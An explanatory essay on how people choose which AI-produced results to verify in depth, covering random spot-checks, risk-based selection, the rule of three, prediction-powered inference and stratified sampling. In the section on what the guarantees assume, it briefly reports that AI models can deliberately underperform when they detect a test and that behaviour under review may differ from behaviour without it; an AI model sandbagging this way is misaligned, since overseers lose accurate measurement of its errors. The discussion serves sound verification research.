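# Choosing which machine-produced results people study in depth

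## Why someone must choose which machine results to read

On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers that an AI system had written after working on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). 王 (2026) reported in the China Science Daily article *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* that, on the advice of a panel of mathematicians, the company published the papers before people had checked, or even understood, all of them.

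AI systems now write proofs, analyse data and propose drug candidates faster than qualified people can read the output. Someone therefore has to choose a few results for close study, and everyone who relies on the rest depends on what those few can reveal about them. People can choose at random, pick results where an error is likely and would be harmful, or look for results that surprise them. It is harder to tell whether any of these methods can expose a mistake repeated across hundreds of results when people read only a handful.

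Checking is in short supply outside mathematics too. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among the scientists who save time by using AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output and 46% spend more than a quarter, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. A backlog of hypotheses also reflects mostly a shortage of laboratory testing and only partly a shortage of readers.

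A second sign comes from usage logs. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one third of their requests. They may also have checked other answers without writing back. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more expertise, which suggests that scientists already ration their attention informally.

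Machines can do part of the checking in mathematics, but not enough to spare people the choice of what to read. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, and about 42% of the main results in the OpenAI release have Lean versions. But Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that a tool checks only the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the claim the author made in words. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Other sciences have nothing like Lean. To check the predicted function of a protein, for example, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. If one AI system judges another's work, people then need grounds to trust the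 judge. Mo (2026) argues in *Position* that this regress ends only in human judgment.

### The basic terms

Suppose a laboratory releases 1,000 AI-written proofs and the field can spare readers for 50. In *deep study*, a competent person reads one result closely or re-tests it, for long enough to judge whether it holds and why. A number theorist who spends three days working through one proof has studied it deeply, but skimming the abstract and noting that a proof checker accepted the file is not enough.

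A *selection rule* is a procedure for choosing which results people study in depth. Reading every proof longer than forty pages is a selection rule, and so is drawing fifty numbers from a hat. The 950 proofs that nobody studies in depth are the *unread remainder*.

Some errors are isolated, but others share a cause and form an *error class*, or systematic error. For example, Lean by convention gives the greatest lower bound of an empty set the value 0, so an object that the author never properly defined can look well defined. Eigner and colleagues list this among the known ways a formal statement can differ from its source. An AI system that overlooks the convention in one proof may overlook it in two hundred. A reader who finds the mistake once and recognises it as systematic can then suspect it in proofs that nobody has read.

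Readers, whether people or programs, also make mistakes. The *detection rate* is the share of real errors that a reader catches, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound results that the reader wrongly marks as faulty. If ten of 100 proofs contain an error and a reader catches six of those ten, the detection rate is 60%. If the same reader also marks nine of the 90 sound proofs as faulty, the false alarm rate is only 10%, but nine of the reader's fifteen alarms are false. When errors are rare, checking false alarms can take up most of even a careful reader's time.

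### Three ways to choose

The simplest rule is to choose at random. In a *random spot-check*, someone draws results by lot, each with a known probability of selection, and readers study the ones drawn. The strongest argument for this method is that nobody has to know beforehand where the errors are. The 50 proofs drawn differ from the other 950 only by chance, so what readers find in them applies to the rest within a margin they can calculate. A developer also can't prepare for the inspection by polishing only the results likely to attract readers.

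The case for *risk-based selection* starts from the cost of reading. If an expert has twenty hours, an hour on a harmless result is an hour taken from a dangerous one. Risk-based selection means choosing results by how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm an error would do, and one can write it as a priority score:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{chance of error} \times \text{harm if wrong} \times \text{chance that reading catches it}}{\text{reading hours}}$$

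A result's priority is the harm that an hour of reading it can be expected to prevent. The two invented examples here measure harm in working days that other people would lose by relying on an error. The first is a proof of a minor lemma. It has a 30% chance of being wrong, and an error would waste 10 days. A reader would have an 80% chance of catching the error and would need 4 hours. The proof's priority is 0.3 × 10 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.6 days saved per hour. The second is a data analysis that a hospital plans to base a large trial on. It has a 5% chance of being wrong, but an error would waste 1,000 days. A reader would have a 50% chance of catching the error and would need 20 hours. The analysis's priority is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.5 / 20 = 1.25 days saved per hour, so it goes first, although it is one-sixth as likely to be wrong and takes five times as long to read.

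However, a small change in the estimated chance of error can reverse the ranking. If the analysis had a 2% chance of error instead of 5%, its score would fall to 0.5 and the lemma would rank first, and few people could say with confidence whether a new AI system errs in 2% or 5% of such analyses. The formula also scores each result alone, so it leaves out the value of discovering that an error in the lemma recurs in two hundred other proofs, which may be worth far more than the ten days at stake in the lemma itself.

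Even a poor guess about where to look can help, at least in theory. In the model of You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, a cheap screening step scores *K* records and people then verify at most *B* of them. A share *p* of the records would repay the effort. Someone who verifies at random finds that share and no more. Someone who ranks the records by score and verifies those at the top can do better, with a hit rate of up to about

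$$p + c\sqrt{\frac{JK}{B}}$$

Here *J* measures, in bits, how much the score reveals about which records are worth verifying, and *c* is at most about 0.59. With 10,000 records, 100 verifications and *p* at 1%, random verification finds one useful record on average. Even if *J* is only 0.0001 bits, about an eight-hundredth of what a perfect score would carry, the ceiling rises to about seven, though the actual number may be lower. You shows that large gains require a score that occasionally takes extreme values; when scores follow a bell curve, the benefit of extra screening grows only logarithmically. The analysis also leaves out the adversarial case, in which someone shapes results to score well.

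One tempting source for the estimates is software that looks for outward marks of credibility, such as whether scientists registered their analysis plan in advance. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts that such checks can help human reviewers do more. But Hullman objects to treating them as sufficient grounds for rejecting work, because the theory behind many of them is contested or incomplete. A fake citation is good evidence of a problem, but a missing registration is much weaker evidence, and a result that reproduces perfectly can still be wrong.

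A *surprise flag* marks a result that departs from what was expected. When an AI analysis contradicts fifty earlier ones, either the analysis or the field is mistaken, and an expert's time is well spent in both cases. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case in which an AI system did better than an expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was searching for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates based on the literature and long experience, and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the system's did. This is a single case that the developer chose to publicise, but it shows why an expert should not simply discard a machine result that looks wrong. Surprise flags do not catch errors that agree with everyone's expectations.

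### How much is wrong, what is wrong, what is worth understanding

Arguments over these rules are often unproductive because people want different things from the reading. A regulator deciding whether to allow an AI system into hospitals may need to know how much of its output is wrong, while an engineer repairing the system needs to know what is going wrong. A mathematician may instead want to find the few proofs worth understanding. Alex Davies of Google DeepMind imagines that this could one day be most of the work left for mathematicians.

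A rule that serves one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another. If readers check the 50 riskiest-looking proofs out of 1,000 and find errors in 20, they have found an efficient way to catch errors, but they cannot conclude that 40% of the 1,000 are wrong, because they picked those proofs for looking bad. Random selection avoids this bias but finds few errors. Mo imagines a biology laboratory with 10,000 AI-suggested compounds, 1% of which exploit quirks in the data instead of real biology. A chemist who tests 100 compounds at random will find one of these on average, which gives a rough idea of the rate but very little idea of the cause. A sound but dull proof is as useful as a brilliant one for estimating the error rate, but few people would choose to read it for understanding or any other purpose.

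### Proposals that mix the rules

In 2026 several authors proposed combining the rules so that no single purpose takes up all the reading hours. These remain proposals, and the closest thing to a trial that any of these authors reports is a run on two short mathematical claims.

In a position paper for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, Mo suggests three levels of review. Software would check every result for consistency, correct format and basic statistics. People would inspect a random sample and any flagged items, and they would fully review all high-stakes claims. Mo also suggests checkpoints where work stops until a person has looked at it, for instance when an AI system's confidence drops below a set level or its output departs from the expected pattern. Systems with a long record of verified work in a field would get lighter supervision.

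This scheme uses all three selection rules, but Mo does not say how large the random sample should be or how readers should divide their time between random and flagged items. If readers pool the two groups and report one error rate, the flagged items will raise it, and the rate won't apply to the unread results. Readers would have to record errors separately for each group. Mo reports no test of the scheme and concedes that tiered review could create bureaucratic bottlenecks.

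*The Verification Bottleneck*, a 2026 workshop paper at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, also uses levels, giving each claim a status based on how deeply it has been verified. Its triage method combines prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide what people verify first. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding later holds up, so the price is a collective estimate of the chance that the finding is true. That estimate could supply the "chance of error" in the priority formula, while anomaly detection works much like a surprise flag. None of the three signals samples results at random, so on their own they would not show how much of the remainder is wrong. The paper's abstract mentions no trial of the method, but it justifies the method by citing a detection rate of only 21% for AI systems looking for errors in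 manuscripts, a figure that predates the strongest models of late 2026.

Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, proposes a different division of labour. Machines would check individual claims, such as whether the numbers agree and the code runs as described, and people would certify whole results and the framing behind them. Journals would publish the level of checking with each paper. Lovén also recognises that such labels can become unreliable. When researchers re-ran the analyses from articles with an open-data badge in one journal issue, they could fully reproduce only one article in fourteen. Lovén's paper is a commentary and does not test the scheme.

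Eigner and colleagues get closest to a working system. In their framework, people freeze the list of claims, and an AI system then writes a separate check of each claim for several tools, such as Lean and the mathematics programs Wolfram Language and MATLAB. If an ambiguity affects whether a claim is true, the system runs both readings. People then look first at claims with split readings, disagreements between tools, and results that came out refuted or inconclusive.

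The demonstration used two claims. The first, that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*, passed with all three tools. The second was that the largest value of *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup> for non-negative *x* is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Lean and Wolfram Language refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, and MATLAB could settle neither. A person would have to say which reading the author meant.

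Eigner and colleagues call this an illustration, not an evaluation. They did not run the later audit stage on the example, and they have not measured how often the framework finds mismatches or how much human time it takes. They also identify a kind of error it can miss. In their implementation, one AI system writes the checks for all three tools, so it can misread a claim the same way each time, and the tools will then agree. The result appears sound and gets the lowest priority for review, so this kind of error could affect hundreds of results without any of them being sent to a person. They suggest having a different model or a human reviewer repeat the audit on a sample, but they have not yet tried this.

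## What a random sample can prove about the unread rest

Eigner and colleagues propose auditing a sample of results a second time. The audit helps people judge the unread results only if they know what they can conclude from the sample. If they draw the sample at random, they can work this out with a short calculation.

### Clean samples and the rule of three

If a share *p* of a large pile of results is wrong, the chance that *n* results drawn at random are all sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When 2% are wrong, a reader who never makes mistakes will find no error in 50 random results 36% of the time, so finding none is poor evidence against a 2% error rate. With 300 results, the chance of finding none falls to 0.2%.

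To get a guarantee, one looks for the error rate at which *n* clean reads would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of *n* results contains no errors, readers can state with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the rate were higher, an error-free sample would turn up less than one time in twenty. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p*, the error rate, is small. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical authors were discussing the rule by 1975, and drug-safety staff use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

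The 95% describes how often the method works, not the probability that a particular pile's error rate is within the limit. Among piles whose error rate is above the limit, at most one in twenty will yield a misleadingly clean sample. Someone with good reason to distrust a system beforehand should still distrust it somewhat after a clean sample.

Lowering the guaranteed maximum failure rate tenfold requires reading about ten times as many results. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers: 29 trials without a failure put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1% and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. Short runs establish little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an AI agent act without review after ten clean approvals, and calculates that the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%.

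The size of the pile hardly matters unless people read a large part of it. At a given error rate, each draw has the same chance of hitting an error whether the pile holds ten thousand results or a million, and removing a few hundred barely changes the rest. After 300 clean reads, at most 97 results are wrong in a pile of 10,000 and about 9,900 in a pile of a million, just under 1% in both cases. If the pile holds only 1,000 results, at most 8 can be wrong, or 0.8%. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) gives the general correction from survey sampling, which multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of results read and *N* is the size of the pile. That factor is 0.7 for 300 out of 1,000 and 0.9997 for 300 out of a million.

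The number of results that could be wrong grows with the total, though the share that could be wrong does not. If people read 300 results from a million and find no errors, about 10,000 could still be wrong. To bring that down to 100, people would need to read about 30,000 and find no errors. At three days per proof, reading 300 would take one person about four working years, and reading 30,000 would take about 400.

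A sample with no errors is also weak evidence that a low error rate has fallen further. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far 520 safety tests with no harmful output should shift belief between two possible rates of harmful output, one half the other. Someone who starts out thinking rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should end up giving the higher rate only a 7% chance. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

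When readers do find errors, the limit rises quickly. The calculation is the same, but it adds up the chances of finding no error, one error and so on, up to the number actually found. With 300 reads, one error raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and two errors raise it to about 2.1%. Readers will then usually want a lower limit as well. For yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval after simulating many methods on samples of up to 100. If a share *p̂* of *n* results is wrong, it runs between

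$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If people read 300 randomly chosen results and find six errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, with an interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. In a million results, that range corresponds to about 9,000 to 43,000 wrong ones.

### Readers who miss errors

Human readers miss errors, and the rule of three has to allow for it. If a reader's detection rate is *s*, a randomly drawn result leads to a discovered error only with probability *ps*: the result must be wrong and the reader must notice. Putting *ps* in place of *p* gives

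$$(1-ps)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

With a detection rate *s* of 0.3, 300 clean reads prove only that less than about 3.3% of the pile is wrong. A pile of a million could then contain 33,000 errors instead of 10,000, and getting back to the 1% limit would take 1,000 clean reads. People therefore need to know *s* before they can interpret a clean sample, and they can measure it by planting errors. But *s* is an average over different kinds of mistake, and if readers never notice one kind, no number of clean reads can limit how common it might be.

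Epidemiologists have long faced this problem when they try to show that a herd or region is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that certainty would require testing every individual with a perfect test, and that neither is possible. The calculations in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* therefore account for infections a test misses and healthy individuals it wrongly marks as infected.

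If readers raise false alarms too, the share of results they mark, *r*, mixes real errors with sound results. Where *a* is the false alarm rate, one can solve for the true error rate:

$$r = ps + (1-p)a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{r-a}{s-a}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the epidemiologists who published it in 1978. For the earlier reader who marked 15 of 100 proofs, with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the formula recovers the true error rate of (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 10%. But the answer depends heavily on the false alarm rate, *a*. With the same 15 marks, the estimated error rate would be 13.5% if *a* were 8%, and 6.3% if it were 12%.

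*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the correction to an automatic scorer in two arms of an experiment and includes the uncertainty about the scorer's error rates in the result. The interval for the difference between the arms then includes zero, so the corrected scores do not show that the arms differ. With human readers, false alarms are easier to check than missed errors, because a colleague can re-examine the few marked results, while missed errors could be anywhere among the unmarked ones.

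Giving every sampled result to two readers may raise *s*, but the gain depends on how often they miss the same errors. If each misses 70% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 49%. Independence is only a guess, though, because readers tend to miss errors in the same difficult passages. *R-BED* gives limits for two safeguards whose dependence is unknown, and these limits apply equally to two readers. Both will miss between 40% and 70% of the errors, so together they catch between 30% and 60%. If 300 double readings find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore between 1.7% and 3.3%. If the second reader instead read 300 new results and neither reader found an error, the limit would be 1.7% for the same work. For proving a low error rate, having the second reader read new results is therefore at least as good as having them reread the same ones.

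### Adding a machine's verdict on every result

A machine reviewer can judge every result, but the share it flags is not a reliable estimate of the error rate. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small random sample, read by people, to correct the estimate based on the machine's verdicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method under this name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Mozer shows that its formula for an average is the same as one survey statisticians published in 1976.

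Let *f* be 1 for a result that the machine flags and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 for a result that a human reader finds wrong and 0 otherwise. With *N* results in the pile and *n* in the human sample, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat p = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i}_{\text{machine flag rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (y_i - f_i)}_{\text{average human-minus-machine difference}}$$

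Suppose a machine flags 12% of a million results as wrong, and people read 400 of the million, drawn at random. They find 40 wrong. The machine had flagged 32 of those 40, plus 12 that the readers consider sound, for a total of 44. It therefore flagged 4 more results than the readers found wrong, which is 1% of the sample. Subtracting that 1% from the machine's 12% gives an estimated error rate of 11%. The human sample alone gives 10%. The combined estimate is higher because the machine flagged 11% of the sample but 12% of all the results, which suggests that the sample contained slightly fewer errors than the rest. The combined estimate also has a smaller margin of error, ±2.2 percentage points instead of ±2.9. Without the machine, people would have to read about 720 results to get the same margin.

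A biased machine does not bias this estimate, because the first term adds its bias and the second subtracts it. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) shows that on average the estimate equals the mean of *f* plus the mean of *y* − *f*, which is the mean of *y*. For example, if readers find a rate of 10% in the sample and the machine flags everything, the flag rate is 100%, the average difference in the sample is 10% − 100% = −90%, and the estimate is 100% − 90% = 10%, the same rate the readers found.

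Inaccurate machine verdicts can still make the estimate less precise. When errors are rare, the simple formula improves precision only if people and the machine disagree about fewer results than there are errors. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the machine's contribution by a weight that analysts choose from the data. The weight approaches zero when the verdicts are uninformative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 10.7% ± 2.0.

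How much reading this saves depends on how closely the machine's verdicts correlate with the human ones. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb that, for large piles, the share of human labels saved is about the square of that correlation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, find the same relationship when comparing translation systems. They note that even a score negatively correlated with human judgement can save work, because it can be given a negative weight. Arawjo suggests using a machine judge only when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, where adding the judge is worth having roughly 1.5 times as many human labels, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

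A machine reviewer saves people little reading when errors are rare. Chen and colleagues give formulas that turn a detection rate and a false alarm rate into a correlation. A machine that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound results saves about 46% of the reading if 10% of the results are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, it saves about 10%, because most of its flags are then false alarms. So as an AI system improves, a given machine reviewer becomes less helpful for measuring the system's remaining error rate.

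The original paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes two cases in which the method increased the number of human labels needed to reach a conclusion. In an analysis of deforestation, the number rose from 35 to 40 because the prediction model was weak. In a study of proteins, where the machine had labelled only 1,000 items, it rose from 652 to 869.

Very small human samples cause a different problem, because the analyst has to estimate the weight from the same few labels that the method is meant to supplement. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate that for bell-shaped data PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels. That threshold is low, but the stated precision can also be wrong. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81, PPI++ intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time,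 less often than intervals from the human labels alone. Splitting the labels and using one half to set the weight for the other corrected the coverage but widened the intervals. Arawjo's software does not report any result with fewer than 15 human labels.

Training the machine on the same sample used to correct it causes a similar problem. In simulations with 200 labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that intervals meant to cover the true value 95% of the time did so 87.1% of the time when analysts reused the labels. Using separate labels for training and correction raised coverage to 94.0%, and the intervals were still about half as long as those from human labels alone.

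People often want separate error rates, say for algebra and for biology. Mozer shows that sharing one correction between the groups biases the comparison whenever the machine errs differently in the two. If the machine overstates the error rate by five points in biology and by none in algebra, the estimated gap will be five points off, however many results people read. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, offer a safer method that uses other tasks to learn how machine scores relate to human ones, but still corrects each task with that task's own labels.

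Arawjo's simulations show that skipping the correction is dangerous even when a machine agrees closely with people. With ratings on a five-point scale, uncorrected machine scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers conventionally call almost perfect. With yes-or-no verdicts, the risk fell as agreement rose but did not disappear.

### What the guarantees assume

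All these calculations assume that chance alone decides which results people read. Suppose that 800,000 of a million results are short and 0.2% of them are wrong, while the other 200,000 are long and 10% of them are wrong, so that 2.2% of all results are wrong. If readers choose 300 results but pick only short ones, they will find no errors 55% of the time and conclude that the error rate is below 1%. Reading more short results would only make them more confident in that wrong conclusion. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, confirm on housing data that when the chance of having a label depends on the unknown answer, every method they tried gives biased estimates, including the plain average of the human labels.

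The same bias can enter after a fair draw. If readers give up on 30 of the 300 results because they are too hard to follow, and replace them with easier ones, they may have discarded most of the errors. It is safer to report the 30 as unresolved. If the other 270 contain no errors, the error rate in the sample could still be as high as 10%, because all 30 could be wrong.

Drawing whole batches weakens the guarantee too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting several pages of one bank statement, or several invoices from one supplier's template, as independent trials. If people draw three batches of 100 results at random, and errors tend to affect whole batches, they have in effect made three draws. If all three are clean, they can conclude only that the error rate is below 63%. Drawing 300 results individually from the whole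 pile avoids this, even if many errors share a cause, because the randomness comes from the draw and not from the errors.

Some results can have a higher chance of selection than others. In Brawand, Peterson and colleagues' *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), people read results more often where they expect the machine to be unreliable, and the method divides each human correction by that result's probability of selection. A correction to a result with a 1% chance of selection therefore counts ten times as much as one to a result with a 10% chance. People can concentrate on suspicious results without biasing the estimated error rate, provided they know every probability and none is zero.

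The guarantee also covers only the set of results people sampled from. Mozer distinguishes between estimating the average of a fixed set and estimating the average of the process that produced it. If a million results already exist, a random sample from them supports a claim about that million, even if the AI system has since changed. The sample supports a claim about next month's output only if the system and the problems people give it stay the same. If an update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 5%, the 300 results people read last month without finding an error will still appear to show a rate below 1%.

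Inspection can itself make the results people read differ from the ones they don't. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that trials under human review measure the failure rate with a reviewer, but an operator who plans to remove the reviewer needs to know the rate without one. Kaur adds that AI models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. Both problems are smaller if people draw the sample after the work is finished, because the system's behavior can't then depend on which results they will read.

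Finally, readers have to agree on what counts as an error. Suppose two groups read the same 300 proofs. One counts only false theorems and finds none, while the other also counts missing steps and finds 24. The first can correctly report an error rate below 1%, and the second a rate of about 8%. Kaur writes of safety tests that the scoring rule defines the event and therefore the rate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that disagreement between people who label text for toxicity or sentiment often reflects different readings rather than carelessness. Milder disagreements arise in mathematics, such as whether the 0.37 in Eigner and colleagues' example is exact or rounded.

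Prediction-powered inference treats the human verdict as the truth, so it cannot correct readers' mistakes. If readers miss half of all errors and raise no false alarms, a pile in which 22% of results are wrong will appear to have an error rate of 11%, with or without the machine. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, therefore add expert review. Ordinary readers label a random sample, experts rule on a random part of that sample, and the experts' rulings are used to correct the readers' labels before those labels are used to correct the machine's. In experiments on artificial and partly artificial data, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using the experts' rulings alone. The experts may concentrate on results where the readers disagree, but they must also review some where the readers agree, because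 two readers can make the same mistake. The estimate still describes what the experts would decide under their own rules, so its accuracy depends on those rules.

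## How to find errors that are rare or clustered

A random sample can show that errors are uncommon, but it is a slow way to find them. If one result in 10,000 contains a particular kind of error, people must read about 30,000 randomly chosen results to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This figure comes from solving the rule of three for sample size. A million results would contain about 100 such errors.

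Errors with a common cause often cluster, which can shorten the search. Suppose a million results contain 1,000 errors, all in one field of 10,000 results, perhaps because the AI system misreads a definition that only this field uses. The error rate is 0.1% overall and 10% within the field. If readers check 300 results drawn uniformly at random from the full million, about three will come from the field. Assuming readers catch every error they read, they have a 26% chance of finding at least one. If they instead read 30 random results from the field, they have a 96% chance with a tenth of the work.

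A single error may look like an accident, so readers usually need a second one before they suspect a common cause. The uniform sample contains two or more errors only 4% of the time, compared with 82% for the 30 reads in the field.

Dividing the results by field saves reading only if the errors cluster by field and people know which field to check. If the errors come instead from Lean's convention about empty sets and are spread evenly over all fields, reading 30 results from one field will find an error only 3% of the time. If people suspect that one field is bad but don't know which, and the million results come from 100 fields of equal size, they will need to read 30 results from each, or 3,000 in total. A uniform sample of 3,000 would work almost exactly as well.

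### Why whole batches are worth less

Clustering also affects how much people learn from each read. Three whole batches of 100 count as only three draws if errors affect entire batches, and the *design effect* extends this to milder clustering. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for groups of equal size:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Here *m* is the number of results in a batch and *r* is the correlation within a batch. Readers can't use an error in one result to predict errors in the rest of its batch when *r* = 0, while each batch is either all wrong or all correct when *r* = 1. Dividing the number of reads by the design effect gives the number of individually drawn results that would estimate the error rate equally well.

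If people read 15 whole batches of 20 and *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so their 300 reads give about as much precision as 29 independent reads. With a true error rate of 20%, the margin of error is then about ±15 percentage points, compared with ±4.5 for 300 independent reads.

Even a weak correlation matters in a large batch. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that at *r* = 0.01, clustering multiplies the standard error by 1.41 with 100 observations per cluster and by 3.31 with 1,000. A thousand reads from one such batch therefore give about as much information as 91 independent reads. In educational research most measured correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, but we have no reason to expect the same range in machine output. Two hundred proofs that rest on the same misread definition, for example, are far more alike than students in the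 same seminar.

People who want to know the error rate should read one result from each of 300 batches rather than 20 from each of 15. Once they have found an error and want to know how far it extends, it makes sense to read its neighbours instead.

### Reading more where errors are likely

In *stratified sampling*, people divide the pile into groups, called strata, before reading anything, and draw a random sample from each. In the example, they might draw 30 results from the suspect field and 270 from the other 990,000. Suppose they find three errors in the field and none elsewhere. Pooling all 300 results would give an error rate of 1%, ten times too high. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the pile gives 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.1%.

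The 270 clean reads show only that less than about 1.1% of the other results are wrong, which could still be almost 11,000 errors. Those errors could include a larger cluster than the one already found.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a more general method in 1952. Each result *i* can have its own probability of selection, *π<sub>i</sub>*, and each error that readers find counts 1/*π<sub>i</sub>* times:

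$$\text{estimated number of errors} = \sum_{\text{results read}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

As before, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the result is wrong and 0 otherwise. A result in the suspect field has a 30 in 10,000 chance of selection, so each error found there represents about 333 errors, and the three errors give an estimate of 1,000. A result elsewhere has a 270 in 990,000 chance, so one error there would represent about 3,667 and raise the estimate to 4,667. The method gives the right total on average, but one error in a lightly sampled part of the pile can change the estimate a lot.

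Weighting cannot correct for results that had no chance of being selected. Volunteers met this problem in November 2026, when they began to prune a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had released together with the AI system Claude. The proof had about 175,000 files, and under the volunteers' working rule, they could delete any part that no other file used. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, found 454,574 such parts in a consolidated version of the proof, 96.5% of which were used within their own file. Because the rule ignored uses within the same file, checking more files in the same way would not have exposed the mistake.

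### A trial on grant records

Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, tried unequal sampling on real records. US foundations and charities briefly describe each grant to a university on their tax returns, and Koomullil wanted to know how much of the money was for research. The returns had 121,070 distinct descriptions, covering 799,675 grants worth $126.4 billion. Some descriptions mattered far more than others. "Education" alone covered 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion.

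A rule-based program and three language models labelled every description. Koomullil then sorted the descriptions into six strata by how the three models had voted. Within each stratum, a description's chance of selection was proportional to its dollar amount, much as in the monetary-unit sampling that auditors use, and the descriptions with the largest amounts were certain to be included. Three people independently read the 651 selected descriptions, then together settled the 152 cases where they had disagreed about whether the purpose was research.

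The machines' uncorrected totals for research ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. Koomullil corrected eight sets of machine predictions against the human labels, and the corrected totals agreed to within $0.4 billion, at around $13.5 billion. The choice of human reader mattered more, since using each person's labels in turn as the truth moved the total by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval.

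Koomullil also asked which descriptions people should read if they can afford only a few. The rule makes a description's chance of selection proportional to

$$\text{dollars} \times \sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

where *f* is the predicted probability that the description counts as research. The square root is largest when *f* is one half, which tends to happen when the AI readers disagree, and it is close to zero when the prediction is nearly certain.

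To test the rule, Koomullil hid the 651 human labels and revealed each one only when a policy selected it. With 100 labels chosen by dollars alone, the typical error in the total was $2.35 billion. A two-stage policy reduced that error by 42%, to $1.36 billion. It chose its first 25 labels by dollars, used them to estimate how the machine votes relate to human judgement, and then chose the other 75 by an equal mixture of the new rule and dollars. The reduction was between 9% and 36% when one person's labels or the majority's served as the truth and the policy tuned itself on the labels it had selected.

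The rule backfired when the predictions were overconfident. With one such predictor, the typical error from 100 labels was $2.39 billion when the rule alone chose them, compared with $1.31 billion when they were chosen by dollars. The rule almost never selected descriptions that the predictor had confidently mislabelled, and it gave very large weights to those it did select. Mixing in dollar-proportional selection reduced the error to $1.41 billion. Koomullil therefore advises reserving part of the budget for a draw that could select any description.

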